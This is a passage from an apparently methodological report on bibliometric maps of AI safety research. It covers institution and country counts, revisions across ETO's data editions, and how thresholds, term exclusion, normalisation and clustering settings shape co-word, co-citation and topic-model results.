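| University of Oxford | 25 | Tsinghua University | 588 |
| Carnegie Mellon University | 17 | Chinese Academy of Sciences | 494 |
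| University of California, Berkeley | 16 | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 452 |
| J.B. Speed School of Engineering | 16 | Stanford University | 445 |

Louisville's position probably depends on Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist there who has long written about AI safety. He has 25 papers in the study, the same number as the whole university. The Speed School, listed separately in joint fourth place, is Louisville's engineering school. Google and DeepMind, which belong to the same parent company, also have separate entries, with seven papers each. If none of those papers overlap, the two combined would rank just behind the five institutions in the table.

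These numbers are so small that a few papers can move an institution several places in the ranking. ETO's counts are much larger, but they reflect a broad definition of safety that favours big computer-science departments. Neither list is a good guide to which institution does the most important work.

Each country's share of papers also depends on the source. The United Kingdom has 19% of the papers in the Scopus study but 4% in ETO's data, while China has 8% in the Scopus study and 12% in ETO's data. British researchers may be more likely to use the phrase "AI safety", which the Scopus search required. Missing affiliations in ETO's data could also explain part of the difference.

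ETO's top ten companies include Microsoft, IBM, Tencent and the car-parts maker Robert Bosch, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. ETO may well have missed some affiliations, but a broad definition of AI safety that brings in more work from large technology and engineering companies could produce the same list. The 2026 survey of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS checked the full texts of its safety papers and found OpenAI authors on 74 and Anthropic authors on 51. Neither count would have reached ETO's top ten, where tenth-placed Baidu had 76 articles, and some of OpenAI's 74 papers came out after ETO's window closed.

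The conference survey's ranking changes with the counting rule. Google DeepMind comes first, with 107 papers, if every affiliation counts, but MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, comes first with 48 if each paper counts only for the organisation that led it. The survey credited MATS even when a paper mentioned it only in the acknowledgements, and a database of affiliations would miss those mentions.

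### Three editions of the same count

ETO has published its AI safety figures three times, starting with *The state of global AI safety research*. Each edition covers six years, and consecutive editions share five of them, so most of the articles would have carried over if the data and methods had stayed the same.

| Years | All safety articles | US share | US articles | US share of the most-cited 10% | China's share |
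|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | about 12,000 (implied) | 58% | 12% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | about 13,500 (implied) | 44% | 12% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 (implied) | 21% | 11,829 | 30% | 12% |

The last two rows are inconsistent. The third edition drops 2018 and adds 2024, which should have raised the US count, since the same edition reports that US output grew by 66% from 2019 to 2024. Instead, the count fell by about 1,700. Rounding cannot explain this, because even with a total of 42,500 and a share of 29.5%, the second edition would have had more than 12,500 US articles.

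A rough calculation gives the size of the revision. If US output grew at a steady rate, the third edition's figures imply about 1,500 US articles in 2019 and 2,500 in 2024. Replacing 2018 with 2024 should have added about 1,000, so the five shared years must have lost around 2,700 US articles, or roughly a fifth. The same calculation for China gives a loss of only a few hundred, although rounding makes that figure uncertain.

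The ranking of institutions changed just as abruptly. In the second edition, Google came first and Tsinghua was the only non-American institution in the top ten. In the third, Google appears to have fallen to seventh, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences rose from outside the top ten to third. One new year of research is unlikely to explain all these changes.

A more likely cause is ETO's update of 16 October 2025. According to its change log, ETO updated its data sources, its classification of research fields and the model that matches affiliations to organisations. *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, which introduced the third edition, describes the resulting affiliation data as more accurate. The new field classification probably had less effect, because ETO identifies AI safety articles with a separate classifier, and the log lists no change to it.

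The new data may have lowered the US count because better matching removed articles that ETO had wrongly credited to American organisations, which would mean the older US shares were too high. ETO may instead have lost genuine affiliations, perhaps because OpenAlex is one of its sources, and the latest share would then be too low.

There is good evidence that many affiliations are now missing. The ten leading countries in the third edition have 31,796 articles between them, even counting internationally co-authored articles more than once, which leaves more than 23,000 unaccounted for. Japan, in tenth place, has only 931, so at least 25 more countries would have to match its output to account for the rest. Many of these articles probably have no recorded country. ETO keeps such articles in the total, which lowers every country's share. If they made up a third of the total, for example, the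 US share of the remaining articles would be about 31%, not 21%.

The earlier fall, from 40% to 30%, is harder to explain. The log lists no change to affiliation matching before October 2025, yet only about 1,500 of the 15,000 articles added between the first two editions were American. Missing affiliations may also have contributed to this fall, since ETO warns that its data for the most recent two years may be substantially incomplete.

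ETO could settle much of this by reanalyzing 2018–2023 with its current system and publishing the number of articles without a country for each year. Until then, the fall from 40% to 21% is not good evidence that the United States is losing ground in AI safety research. The growth rates within the third edition, 365% for Chinese output and 66% for American output, are better evidence of a relative shift, although uneven gaps in the affiliation data could affect them too.

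## What happens to a co-word map when terms are excluded or the threshold moves?

Two people can draw quite different co-word maps from the same AI safety papers because each has to decide which words to include. Some of these decisions only make the map tidier, but others determine whether the field looks like one community or several.

### How words become points on a map

The terms on a co-word map come from keyword lists or running text. Authors supply some keywords, and a database's indexers may add others. Software typically extracts noun phrases from running text. These are strings of nouns and adjectives that end in a noun, such as "adversarial attack". Waltman and colleagues mapped 21 medical and life-science fields using noun phrases from titles and abstracts, and kept 2,000 per field.

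Indexers' keywords can be out of date or too general, a problem known as the indexer effect. *Knowledge Discovery Through Co-Word Analysis* (He, 1999) describes a study in which experts checked the keywords in one database. Most of their comments were favourable, but they found that some keywords were too general, a few specific terms were missing, and indexers sometimes put the emphasis in the wrong place. Title words don't depend on an indexer, but authors choose titles partly to attract readers, and a title phrased as a rhetorical question may contain no technical terms. The paper also reports a 1989 comparison by Whittaker, which found that keywords and title words gave similar pictures, with considerably more detail in the keyword version.

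The mapmaker then merges synonyms. But Waltman and colleagues did not merge "MRI" with "magnetic resonance imaging", and they estimated that synonyms affected about 40% of the physics and engineering terms they identified in neuroimaging. They considered this acceptable because synonyms usually end up close together on the map. However, leaving synonyms separate lowers the count of each variant. For example, 12 papers about attacking a model to find its weaknesses might include five that say "red teaming", four that say "red-teaming" and three that say "red team". With a threshold of 10, the topic would appear on the map only if someone merged the variants first.

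The counting rule also affects which terms meet the threshold. Binary counting counts a term once per abstract, however often it occurs there. Full counting includes every repetition, so a single abstract that mentions "reward hacking" five times could be enough for the term to meet a threshold of five. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh avoided this by using binary counting for their map of 383 papers.

A keyword appears only once in a list, so for keyword lists "full counting" instead means counting every pair of keywords on a record as one whole link. A record with 20 keywords therefore adds 190 links to the map, while a record with five adds 10. Fractional counting gives each link from a long list less weight.

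A threshold removes rare terms, but general terms need a different filter. VOSviewer, van Eck and Waltman's mapping program, gives each term from running text a relevance score based on the other terms it occurs with. "Result" occurs with much the same mix of terms as the average term, so it scores low. "Sparse autoencoder" occurs with a narrower set and scores higher. Waltman and colleagues call this filtering crucial, because general phrases such as "study" and "patient" belong to no single topic and distort the map. In an AI corpus, "patient" would help identify a paper's topic, so no fixed list of general terms suits every field.

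Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh report a relevance score of "at least 60%". This probably refers to the program's default, which keeps the highest-scoring 60% of the terms. If so, the filter removed the other 40%, regardless of how many were too general to be useful.

The last step is normalisation. A simpler form of the association strength described earlier is

a(i,j) = c(i,j) / (n(i) × n(j)),

where c(i,j) is the number of papers that contain both terms, and n(i) and n(j) are the numbers that contain each. Multiplying the result by the number of papers in the corpus gives what He calls the proximity index. A proximity of 1 means that two terms occur together exactly as often as chance would predict.

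### Six papers with and without the search term

Suppose a search for "AI safety" finds six papers. Three also contain "reinforcement learning" and "exploration", and the other three contain "governance" and "regulation". The table compares the search term's links with the links inside each group, using several measures that He describes. The inclusion index is the number of papers that contain both terms divided by the number that contain the rarer term. The equivalence index is the square of the number that contain both terms divided by the product of the numbers that contain each term.

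| Measure | "AI safety" with any other term | Two terms in the same group |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with both terms | 3 | 3 |
| Inclusion index | 1 | 1 |
| Equivalence index | 0.5 | 1 |
| Association strength | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Proximity index | 1 | 2 |

When the map includes the search term "AI safety", all five terms form one network, in which "exploration" connects to "regulation" through "AI safety". Removing the search term leaves two separate pairs, even though the six papers are the same.

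Association strength makes the search term's links half as strong as the links within a group, but it does not remove them, because only a count of zero gives a strength of zero. The inclusion index does not weaken them at all. These links are uninformative because a term that occurs in every paper also occurs in every paper that contains any other term, so its proximity to every other term is always 1. The links result from the search and are not evidence that researchers in reinforcement learning and governance have anything in common.

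The search term also affects the clusters. Normalising by each term's total links, using the formula given earlier, produces strengths of 1.5 and 3, the same two-to-one ratio. With the resolution parameter at 1, the best grouping puts "AI safety" with one of the pairs and leaves the other pair alone. Choosing either pair gives a score of 5, so the search term's colour is arbitrary. If the parameter falls below 0.5, all five terms merge into one cluster. Without the search term, the two pairs stay separate at any positive setting.

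A connection that does not depend on the search term would remain if that term were deleted. If a seventh paper contained "AI safety", "exploration" and "regulation", deleting "AI safety" would leave a link between the other two. The link would be weak, with an association strength of 0.06, but it would reflect something an author wrote about.

Excluding the search term is justified when papers were selected for containing it and the map is meant to show how topics within the corpus relate. VOSviewer's relevance filter may remove the term from a map of titles and abstracts, but the program does not apply that filter to keyword lists, so the mapmaker has to remove the term from those by hand.

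A term is worth keeping in the map if papers could be selected without it. A classifier selected ETO's corpus, and only some of the papers contain the phrase "AI safety", so its links show which topics go with that label. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's query accepted any of three word stems, so only some of their papers contain "robust". Deleting "robust" from the map would remove a real difference between the papers, but all the papers it brought in would stay in the corpus.

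Deleting generic terms takes judgment. A map loses little without "approach" or "paper", but "risk", "trust" and "transparency" can look generic in an AI safety corpus and still connect technical work with policy. Deleting enough shared terms can split almost any map. The best protection is to choose the exclusions before seeing the map, publish the list, and show the map with and without those terms. Topic models raise a similar problem with stop words, the common words an analyst removes beforehand.

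He reports two early experiments on this. In 1986, Callon took a map of patents and deleted words that tied the whole field together without adding information. He found that this simplified the structure but did not otherwise change it. Callon and colleagues also replaced manual indexing with automatic indexing on a small set of documents about dietary fibre. General and redundant words disappeared, many more specific topics appeared at the edges, and one type of map became richer and more detailed.

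The patent map held together, unlike the map in the six-paper example, presumably because the remaining words in the patents had many links to one another. Both experiments came from people who had developed the method. The only way to find out whether a map of AI safety would also hold together is to draw it with and without the excluded terms.

### What a threshold leaves off

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh required a term to occur in at least 10 papers, and Azmi and colleagues required a keyword to occur at least five times. These thresholds are hard to compare because the corpora differ in size. Ten papers are 2.6% of Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's 383, while five records are 0.8% of Azmi and colleagues' 608. For the 2,328 safety papers in *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a threshold as strict as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's would be 61 papers.

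Even a threshold of 10 would hide some topics in that corpus. It has only nine papers on control, which is research on limiting the harm an AI system can do even if it is misaligned. It has five on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the misbehavior. A term that occurs in only one of these groups cannot reach 10. At a threshold of five, a term specific to model organisms would appear on the map only if all five papers contained it.

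The word "control" would probably pass the threshold easily, because researchers also use it for steering robots and keeping industrial processes stable. The map could then have a large point labelled "control" even though the research on controlling misaligned AI was missing.

A topic can also miss the threshold because its researchers have not settled on a vocabulary. If 60% of the papers on a topic use the same term, the topic needs 17 papers before that term appears in 10. New topics are the most likely to have this problem, since they have few papers and several competing names.

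But a very low threshold is no better. If two terms occur in only one paper, and it is the same paper, their association strength is 1, three times the strength within the groups in the six-paper example. Without a threshold, the strongest links on the map would therefore reflect one author's choice of words. In *Why Words and Co-words Cannot Map the Development of the Sciences*, a study of biochemistry articles, Leydesdorff (1997) kept only words that occurred at least three times in one of the articles, mainly to limit computation. He noted, however, that weakly linked words might be a source of innovation.

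Mapmakers can check how much a map depends on its threshold by mapping the same corpus at several thresholds. A cluster that appears at thresholds of both five and 10 is more credible than one that appears at only one of them. When a topic is missing from the map, anyone can check its count in the original records before concluding that nobody works on it.

### Azmi and colleagues' map of 608 records

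Azmi and colleagues searched titles, abstracts and keywords in Scopus for "AI safety" or "safe AI". They describe their 608 records as the most cited, but do not say how many the search found. The selection cannot have been very strict, since only 286 of the records average at least one citation a year.

They then cleaned the names and keywords and drew maps in VOSviewer. They included keywords that occurred at least five times, authors with at least two papers, and countries with at least three. They used full counting for keywords and fractional counting for co-authorship. Because they published these settings, others can work out how they affected the results.

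The most common keyword was "AI safety", with 223 occurrences, followed by "artificial intelligence" with 166 and "reinforcement learning" with 66. "AI safety" ranks first largely because the search used that phrase to select the papers. Azmi and colleagues conclude that the field combines technical innovation with benefits to society, and that AI safety is "the thread that ties them together", but a search phrase will nearly always link the topics in the papers it selects. A better test would be to remove "AI safety", "safe AI" and "artificial intelligence" from the map and see whether the technical and social topics are still connected.

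The cleaning was also incomplete. "Reinforcement learnings" is counted separately, with 38 occurrences in addition to the 66 for "reinforcement learning", and "machine-learning" has 32 in addition to the 47 for "machine learning". Merging the variants would give reinforcement learning between 66 and 104 occurrences and machine learning between 47 and 79, depending on how many records contain both forms. Machine learning could then rank well above its current eighth place.

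The list of common keywords also includes "human", with 32 occurrences, and "article", with 26. Hardly any author would choose "article" as a keyword, so the study's "author keywords" probably include labels that the database's indexers added. Azmi and colleagues interpret "human" as a sign of interdisciplinary work on the human factor, but it is much weaker evidence of that if an indexer added it as a routine label. Fifteen of the records are conference reviews, which summarise whole volumes of proceedings. Two keywords can occur together in such a record even if no author used them together.

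The links between more specific terms are more credible. The map has a cluster of terms about ethics, governance and responsible AI, and a strong connection between "existential risk", "superintelligence" and "value alignment". The search phrases cannot have created these links directly, because none of these terms was part of the search. But a term meets the threshold if it appears in five records, even if one person wrote all five. Yampolskiy's 25 papers could be enough on their own to get terms such as "superintelligence" onto the map and link them. Counting the different authors who use each term would show whether this happened.

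Azmi and colleagues also say that studies of governance form relatively isolated clusters, with less than 10% "cross-referencing". They attribute this to an analysis of citation networks, but their maps show keywords, authors and countries, and they do not explain how they calculated the figure. A keyword map cannot show how often one group of papers cites another. Until they publish the calculation, the figure is not good evidence that governance research is isolated.

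The study's finding that technical work dominates comes from the subject areas that Scopus assigns to journals and proceedings, so it does not depend on the keyword settings, though it does depend on the database and the search phrase. Of the 608 records, 455 (75%) are in computer science, compared with 77 (13%) in the social sciences and the same number in the arts and humanities. The study reports 40% for computer science because it divides by the total number of subject labels, and many papers have more than one.

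### Can words that change their meaning map a science?

Co-word maps assume that a word means the same thing wherever it occurs. Leydesdorff tested this assumption on 18 biochemistry articles about a single species of slime mould. The topic was deliberately narrow, so the vocabulary should have been about as stable as possible.

Leydesdorff had 1,287 words left after removing common function words and rare words. For each article, he used factor analysis, which finds groups of items that vary together, to compare how the words were spread over the introduction, methods, results and conclusion. In 17 of the 18 articles, the words fell into three clear groups, for theory, observation and method. In one article, for example, "increase" belonged with the observations and "decrease" with the theory, because the researchers had measured an increase and inferred a decrease.

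These groups did not carry over from one article to the next. Of the 95 words beginning with A, 39 changed groups in at least one article, including central terms such as "aggregation" and "ATP". Words about methods were the most stable, with about 76% of their correlations between articles statistically significant, compared with 29% for words about observations and 18% for those about theory. Leydesdorff concluded that when a co-word map changes, nobody can tell whether the research has changed or only the use of words.

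Courtial (1998), in *Comments on Leydesdorff's article*, defended co-word analysis. According to He's summary, Courtial argued that the method uses words as signs of links between texts and does not rely on their meanings. What matters, on this view, is that a word appears with one term in one place and with another elsewhere. Leydesdorff (1998), in *Reply about using co‐words*, insisted that such links cannot justify conclusions about a topic's strategic position in a field.

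Leydesdorff's evidence does not fully support the article's sweeping title. ATP is the same molecule in a methods section as in a theoretical argument, so a word can change its role without misleading anyone about the topic. The sample was also very small. But Courtial's defence has a drawback. Most people who look at a co-word map want to treat its clusters as research topics, which requires the words to mean something.

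"Alignment", for example, has different senses in safety and ethics research. Courtial could reply that the different links of the two senses are the interesting finding. But an ordinary map puts both senses at a single point, which looks like a bridge between the two communities. Removing the word might make the communities look more separate than they are. Someone has to read the papers to find out whether the researchers are working on the same problem. In their later study of 3,555 safety and ethics papers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used term networks for initial exploration, then categorised the papers' risks and remedies by hand from the titles and abstracts.

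If Leydesdorff's result for methods applies to AI safety, the names of techniques should be more reliable on a map than broad words such as "alignment" or "safety". Petrovich mentions limiting the map to a short period and a field with a uniform vocabulary as another precaution. That could work for one branch of AI safety, but it would not help determine whether safety and ethics are separate communities, since it assumes that everyone on the map uses words the same way.

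Heimeriks et al. (2005) keep more of each word's context by counting combinations of a title word and a cited reference. "Alignment" in a paper that cites work on reward design would then be a different item from "alignment" in a paper that cites work on justice. They tried the method on information science and judged that the maps adequately represented its research topics. For AI safety, the method would need good reference lists, which databases often lack for conference papers and forum posts.

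## How far does a co-citation map depend on its settings?

A co-citation map links works that later papers cite together, so it avoids the problem of words with several meanings. But the mapmaker must still choose a citation threshold, a way of normalising the counts and a level of detail for the clusters. Any of these choices can decide whether a line of research appears on the map.

### An example with three works

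Suppose 100 papers cite work A, 100 cite work B, and 20 cite both. Only eight papers cite work C, which is new, but all eight also cite A. By raw counts, A has a stronger link with B than with C.

Many mapmakers correct for size with the cosine,

cosine(i,j) = c(i,j) / √(n(i) × n(j)),

where c(i,j) is the number of papers that cite both works, and n(i) and n(j) are the numbers that cite each. The name comes from geometry. If a column of ones and zeros records which papers cite a work, the formula gives the cosine of the angle between two such columns, as *Frozen Footprints* (2008) explains. The table also includes the simpler form of association strength, which divides by n(i) × n(j) without taking the square root.

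| Measure | A–B | A–C |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that cite both | 20 | 8 |
| Cosine | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Association strength | 0.002 | 0.01 |

Both corrections make A–C the stronger link, but it is 1.4 times as strong as A–B with the cosine and five times as strong with association strength.

Now suppose the map includes only works with at least 10 citations. This threshold removes C and, with it, the strongest link in the example. Normalisation cannot restore that link because it is applied after C has been removed.

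The cosine already gives less weight to links that rest on few citations. If only one paper cited C, and that paper also cited A, the cosine would fall to 0.10, while association strength would still be 0.01. But the cosine also gives less weight to links between papers with very different citation counts. If 10,000 papers cited A, the cosine between A and C would be only 0.03, even though every paper that cites C also cites A. This could hide real connections in AI safety, where new work often builds on a few famous papers.

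Duplicate records can distort a map whether or not they meet the citation threshold. Suppose six papers cite a work as a preprint, six others cite the conference version, and all 12 also cite A. Unless the mapmaker merges the two records, the work disappears at a threshold of 10 and appears twice at a threshold of five. When it appears twice, each version has a cosine of 0.24 with A, compared with 0.35 for the merged record. The two versions are not linked, because no paper cites both.

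### Why new work appears late

Mapmakers first used high thresholds because computers were slow. *Which type of citation analysis generates the most accurate taxonomy* (Klavans and Boyack, 2015) reports that the Science Citation Index for 1972 contained 867,600 references, far more than Small and Griffith could cluster. Of the 1,832 works they kept, 522 ended up in no cluster.

Later maps of the same database included many more works. One of Small's had 72,077, and Len Simon of the Center for Research Planning used 195,036. They chose different thresholds because Small wanted only the hottest topics, while Simon wanted the warm and cold ones too. A topic could therefore be missing from Small's map but appear on Simon's, even if many people were working on it.

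Even a lenient citation threshold removes most cited works. In *Co-Citation Analysis, Bibliographic Coupling, and Direct Citation*, Boyack and Klavans (2010) mapped about 2.15 million biomedical articles published from 2004 to 2008. To be kept, a work needed two citations from a given year's articles if it was published the year before, three if it was two years old, and five if it was older. This kept about 2.5 million of the 15.5 million cited works, or 16%, though these accounted for 62% of the citations.

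A fixed citation threshold excludes a larger share of new papers than of older ones. Klavans and Boyack looked at nearly 1.5 million articles and reviews from 2010, across all of science. By the end of 2012, these papers had an average of 5.1 citations each, and 28.4% had none. Most were therefore below a threshold of 10 after two to three years.

AI papers probably collect citations faster than papers in many other fields, but AI also changes faster. A co-citation map drawn at the end of 2025 would probably have left out most of that year's papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback because they had not yet been cited enough, even though the topic had grown greatly since 2021.

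Mapmakers can partly correct for this delay by clustering the older works first and then assigning new papers to those clusters based on their references. In an example from Boyack and Klavans, a paper that cites two works in one cluster and one in another counts as two-thirds in the first and one-third in the second. But a new topic still cannot have its own cluster until later papers cite its founding works together. Until then, its papers will be spread over clusters about older subjects.

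### What coupling and direct citation show instead

*Multiplex coupling* (2026) credits Persson with distinguishing a field's intellectual base, the works that its papers cite together, from its research fronts, the groups of papers linked by bibliographic coupling. Maps of the two can look quite different. Boyack and Klavans describe a 2005 comparison in which Jarneving drew both kinds of map from one sample of articles. After thresholding, the coupling map had 1,691 articles and the co-citation map had 2,094, but only 612 were on both.

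*Quantifying the changing role of past publications* (2016) points out that a disappearing field gradually fades from a co-citation network but stays in a coupling network, where the links never change. If a group of alignment researchers had given up on an idea, a co-citation map based on recent papers would show it shrinking, while a coupling map of all their papers would still show it at full strength.

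Boyack and Klavans tested which type of citation link gives the most accurate clusters. They measured how similar the language was within each cluster, and how well the clusters concentrated papers that acknowledged grants from the US National Institutes of Health. Bibliographic coupling did best on both measures. Co-citation scored 5% lower on language and 3% lower on grants, while direct citation scored 29% lower on language and 8% lower on grants.

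Klavans and Boyack got a different result in a later study, which used 37,207 papers with at least 100 references each. They assumed that such a paper usually surveys a single topic, so a good set of clusters should put most of its references in the same cluster. Direct citation did this best for 86.1% of the papers, coupling for 13.7%, and co-citation for very few. For example, one paper on science mapping had 44 references in its largest direct-citation cluster, 39 in its largest coupling cluster, and seven in its largest co-citation cluster.

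Klavans and Boyack think the length of the period explains most of the reversal. The first study covered five years, which is too short for many papers in the set to have cited one another. The direct-citation map in the second study covered 1996 to 2012. The result impressed them enough that they stopped working on co-citation, which they had promoted for years.

But the second test favored the direct-citation map. That map used 17 years of papers, while the co-citation map used three and the coupling map one, so the last two contained far fewer of the references. The scoring treated each missing reference as its own cluster, which lowered both maps' scores. The test also used citations to judge maps that were themselves built from citations, as Klavans and Boyack acknowledge. They add that the 37,207 papers supplied only 0.9% of the links in the direct-citation map.

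Coupling looks like the best choice for a map of current AI safety research, since most of the papers are recent and the corpora are small. *Granularity of algorithmically constructed publication-level classifications of research publications* (2018) uses direct citation but says that coupling may be preferable for small and medium datasets. Co-citation is better suited to showing which older works AI safety researchers treat as belonging together.

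### How the resolution parameter sets the number of clusters

Early co-citation maps used single-link clustering, which puts two works in the same cluster if any chain of sufficiently strong links connects them. This often produced enormous clusters whose opposite ends had little in common. Small limited the size of clusters to deal with this, which added another setting that affected the map.

Many newer methods are based on modularity, which compares the links inside clusters with the number expected by chance. CitNetExplorer, van Eck and Waltman's direct-citation program, uses a variant that works much like the method behind the information science map, but with different link strengths and a different penalty. The links from each paper to the works it cites within the network have equal strengths that add up to one. The penalty for a pair in the same cluster is γ/(2n) in each direction,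 where γ is the resolution parameter and n is the number of papers in the network.

It follows that joining two groups raises the score if

R > γ × n₁ × n₂ / n,

where R is the number of points that pass between the groups, and n₁ and n₂ are their sizes.

Suppose a network of 1,000 papers includes 100 on AI safety and 100 on AI ethics, and each of these 200 cites at least one other paper in the network. The two groups then have 200 points in total. With γ at 1, joining the groups raises the score if more than 10 points, or 5% of the total, cross between them. With γ at 5, more than 50 points, or 25%, must cross. If 10% cross, the groups score higher joined when γ is 1 but higher separate when it is 5. Someone therefore has to decide how much mutual citation would make safety and ethics one community before a map like this can show whether they are separate.

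Clusters also depend on the size of the corpus, so a careless search can alter even those that contain none of the irrelevant papers it brings in. If the search adds another 1,000 papers on an unrelated subject, n doubles and the requirement at γ = 1 falls from 10 points to five. Two groups with eight points between them, which would have stayed apart before, would now merge even though none of their references had changed.

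Van Eck and Waltman clustered 28,482 publications on the measurement of science and related subjects. They raised the parameter from its default of 1 to 5 to get more detail, and found a cluster of 1,105 publications on science mapping, but they do not report how many clusters either setting produced. They then clustered those 1,105 publications separately with the parameter back at 1, and four clusters appeared on the map. Although the parameter was lower, the penalty for each pair was about five times as high as before, because the network was so much smaller. The parameter's value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the network.

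Klavans and Boyack produced 114, 849, 10,059 and 91,726 clusters from one set of direct-citation links by raising the resolution parameter a thousandfold in steps and lowering the minimum cluster size. They prefer the finest version for questions about which topics are growing or receiving funding, but they leave open which level is best in general. A finding that AI safety has eight branches would therefore depend partly on the settings used.

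Even with fixed settings, the result can vary from one run to the next because many clustering programs start from a random arrangement. Boyack and Klavans compared single runs on a co-citation network of about 2.1 million documents, using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for groupings that agree only by chance. Agreement between runs was poor, averaging 0.32.

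To get more stable clusters, they ran the program 10 times and kept only pairs of papers that landed together in at least six runs. Two such combined results scored over 0.80. The threshold of six was a compromise, because requiring seven runs left out too many papers and requiring five joined many of them into one giant cluster. They used a layout program rather than the modularity method, and a small map may be more stable, but anyone who publishes a single run should still say whether a second run gave the same clusters.

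### Three poles that survived a change of threshold

Some features of a map can stay the same when its settings change. In *Co-citation and Co-authorship Networks of Statisticians*, Ji, Jin and colleagues (2022) collected 83,331 papers from 36 journals and mapped authors who were cited together from 1991 to 2000. They counted a joint citation only if both cited papers were from roughly the previous ten years. They removed authors with fewer than 60 joint citations in total, linked any two remaining authors who had at least two joint citations with each other, and kept only the largest connected group.

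The authors spread out in a rough triangle, with Bayesian statistics, biostatistics and nonparametric statistics at the corners. Those whose joint citations came mostly from one area were near its corner, and those cited across all three were in the middle. An author's position depends on who cites them and alongside whom. Donald Rubin, for instance, appeared among specialists in longitudinal data, a subject he rarely worked on, because papers often cited him alongside them.

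Ji and colleagues redrew the map with thresholds of 50 and 70.

| Threshold | Authors on the map |
|---|---|
| 50 | 3,125 |
| 60 | 2,831 |
| 70 | 2,558 |

The map had 18% fewer authors at the highest threshold than at the lowest. The triangle changed shape and some authors changed clusters, but its corners still represented the same three areas, and the 15 smaller areas inside it stayed largely the same. The broad division is therefore more reliable than the position of any one author.

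The test is limited because Ji and colleagues had told the algorithm to look for three main areas, so it was bound to find three at every threshold. The test does show that they were the same three each time. When Ji and colleagues asked for four areas on the original map, biostatistics split in two and the others stayed the same. They preferred three because the fit was better and the two halves of biostatistics were more alike than the other areas. They chose 15 smaller areas because that number gave the most reasonable result in the range from 10 to 20.

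Statistics is also a much older field than AI safety, and the thresholds were fairly close together. In a young field, the same test could remove whole topics. A more informative test would be to vary the threshold, the number of areas and the time window together and see which divisions remain.

### CSET's eight clusters of safety research

The maps by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, Roytburg and Miller, and Azmi and colleagues all use links other than co-citation. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (Benk, Kerstan and colleagues, 2023) used co-citation to look for schools of thought, but in a neighbouring field. Its 1,156 core articles cited 36,306 others.

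In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used citation links to study safety research itself. They worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whose Map of Science sorts research from all fields into clusters. They call the clusters "citation-based", not co-citation clusters, so their study is not a co-citation map of alignment research.

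They define AI safety as technical research on identifying and avoiding unintended behaviour, and they looked for three kinds. Robustness research deals with systems that usually work well but fail in certain circumstances. Interpretability research tries to make the inner workings of models understandable. Reward learning research tries to get a system to learn what people want instead of following a goal written by a programmer.

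Toner and Acharya drew up keywords for each area. They found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI. They read the titles of 20 to 30 papers from each and kept the 13 clusters that seemed to be about safety. They then checked a random sample of titles and abstracts from each and dropped any cluster in which fewer than 40% of the papers were relevant. Eight clusters remained, with 15,197 papers.

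| Area | Main subject of the cluster | Papers | Estimated share relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial examples | 4,406 | 96% |
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, poisoned data and backdoors | 967 | 82% |
| Robustness | Testing and verification | 781 | 79% |
| Interpretability | Understanding machine-learning models | 3,521 | 86% |
| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
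| Reward learning | Robots that learn from and work with people | 2,252 | 68% |
| Reward learning | Inferring goals from behaviour and feedback | 1,352 | 81% or 56% |
| Reward learning | People teaching robots | 435 | 62% or 59% |

Each estimate has a margin of about 10 percentage points. The brief's main text and appendix give different figures for the last two clusters. Together, the estimates imply that between 12,400 and 12,700 of the papers were relevant.

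The exact cut-off of 40% made little difference. The rule removed five clusters with shares of 12% to 28%, and the lowest estimate for any cluster it kept was 56%. Any cut-off between 28% and 56% would have kept the same eight clusters.

The rule that half the papers had to be about AI mattered much more. It excluded the cluster most explicitly about AI safety, 1,268 papers on AI risk and the future of AI, because the cluster also contained a lot of philosophy and futurism. Its most-cited works included Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper that turned worries about advanced AI into technical research questions. An estimated 41% of the cluster was relevant, just enough to pass the 40% rule. Toner and Acharya noticed the cluster while exploring and described it in an appendix, but did not include it in their main totals.

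The keywords probably also influenced the results. The largest cluster, almost entirely about adversarial examples (the altered inputs used in adversarial attacks), had 72% of the robustness papers. Toner and Acharya included "adversarial example" and "adversarial learning" as keywords but left out "distributional shift", the term for conditions that differ from those in training, because researchers use it in so many areas of machine learning. Clusters about distributional shift were therefore less likely to make the first list.

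Reward learning was the least natural fit. All three of its clusters belonged to research on human-robot interaction, and much of that work aimed to make robots more responsive to their users. Some relevant work may have been in a larger cluster on ordinary reinforcement learning, where safety papers were too small a share to pass the tests. Finer clusters might have separated those safety papers from the rest.

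Toner and Acharya found that the United States led in all three areas. The European Union was a close second in interpretability, while China had grown quickly in robustness. They also estimated that safety made up less than 1% of AI research, by comparing the eight clusters with nearly 2,000 AI clusters containing over 1.9 million papers. This estimate includes every paper in the eight clusters, even irrelevant ones, but no safety papers from outside them. ETO's later estimate of 2% used a broader definition.

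CSET updated its map in August 2021, before the study came out, and the eight clusters no longer existed in their original form. Toner and Acharya found a fairly similar cluster in the new map for each of them, which suggests that the clusters' subjects did not depend on one version of the map. But they do not say how many papers changed clusters. If CSET published the old and new membership lists, others could check whether the boundaries were also stable.

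## Do topic models and language-model classifiers give stable topics?

Topic models and language-model classifiers work from the text, so unlike co-citation maps, they can include forum posts that have no reference list and brand-new papers. But a topic model can give different topics each time someone runs it on the same papers. Changing its settings or rewording a classifier's instructions can also change the topics.

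### How the methods work

LDA (latent Dirichlet allocation), which Blei, Ng and Jordan introduced in 2003, treats each paper as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words with different probabilities. It ignores word order. A common version works like this:

1. The user chooses the number of topics.
2. The program assigns every word in every paper to a topic at random.
3. It then goes through the words one at a time and draws a new topic for each. A topic is more likely if it already has many of the other words in that paper, and if the word makes up a large share of that topic across the corpus.
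4. It repeats this, often more than a thousand times, until the overall pattern settles down.

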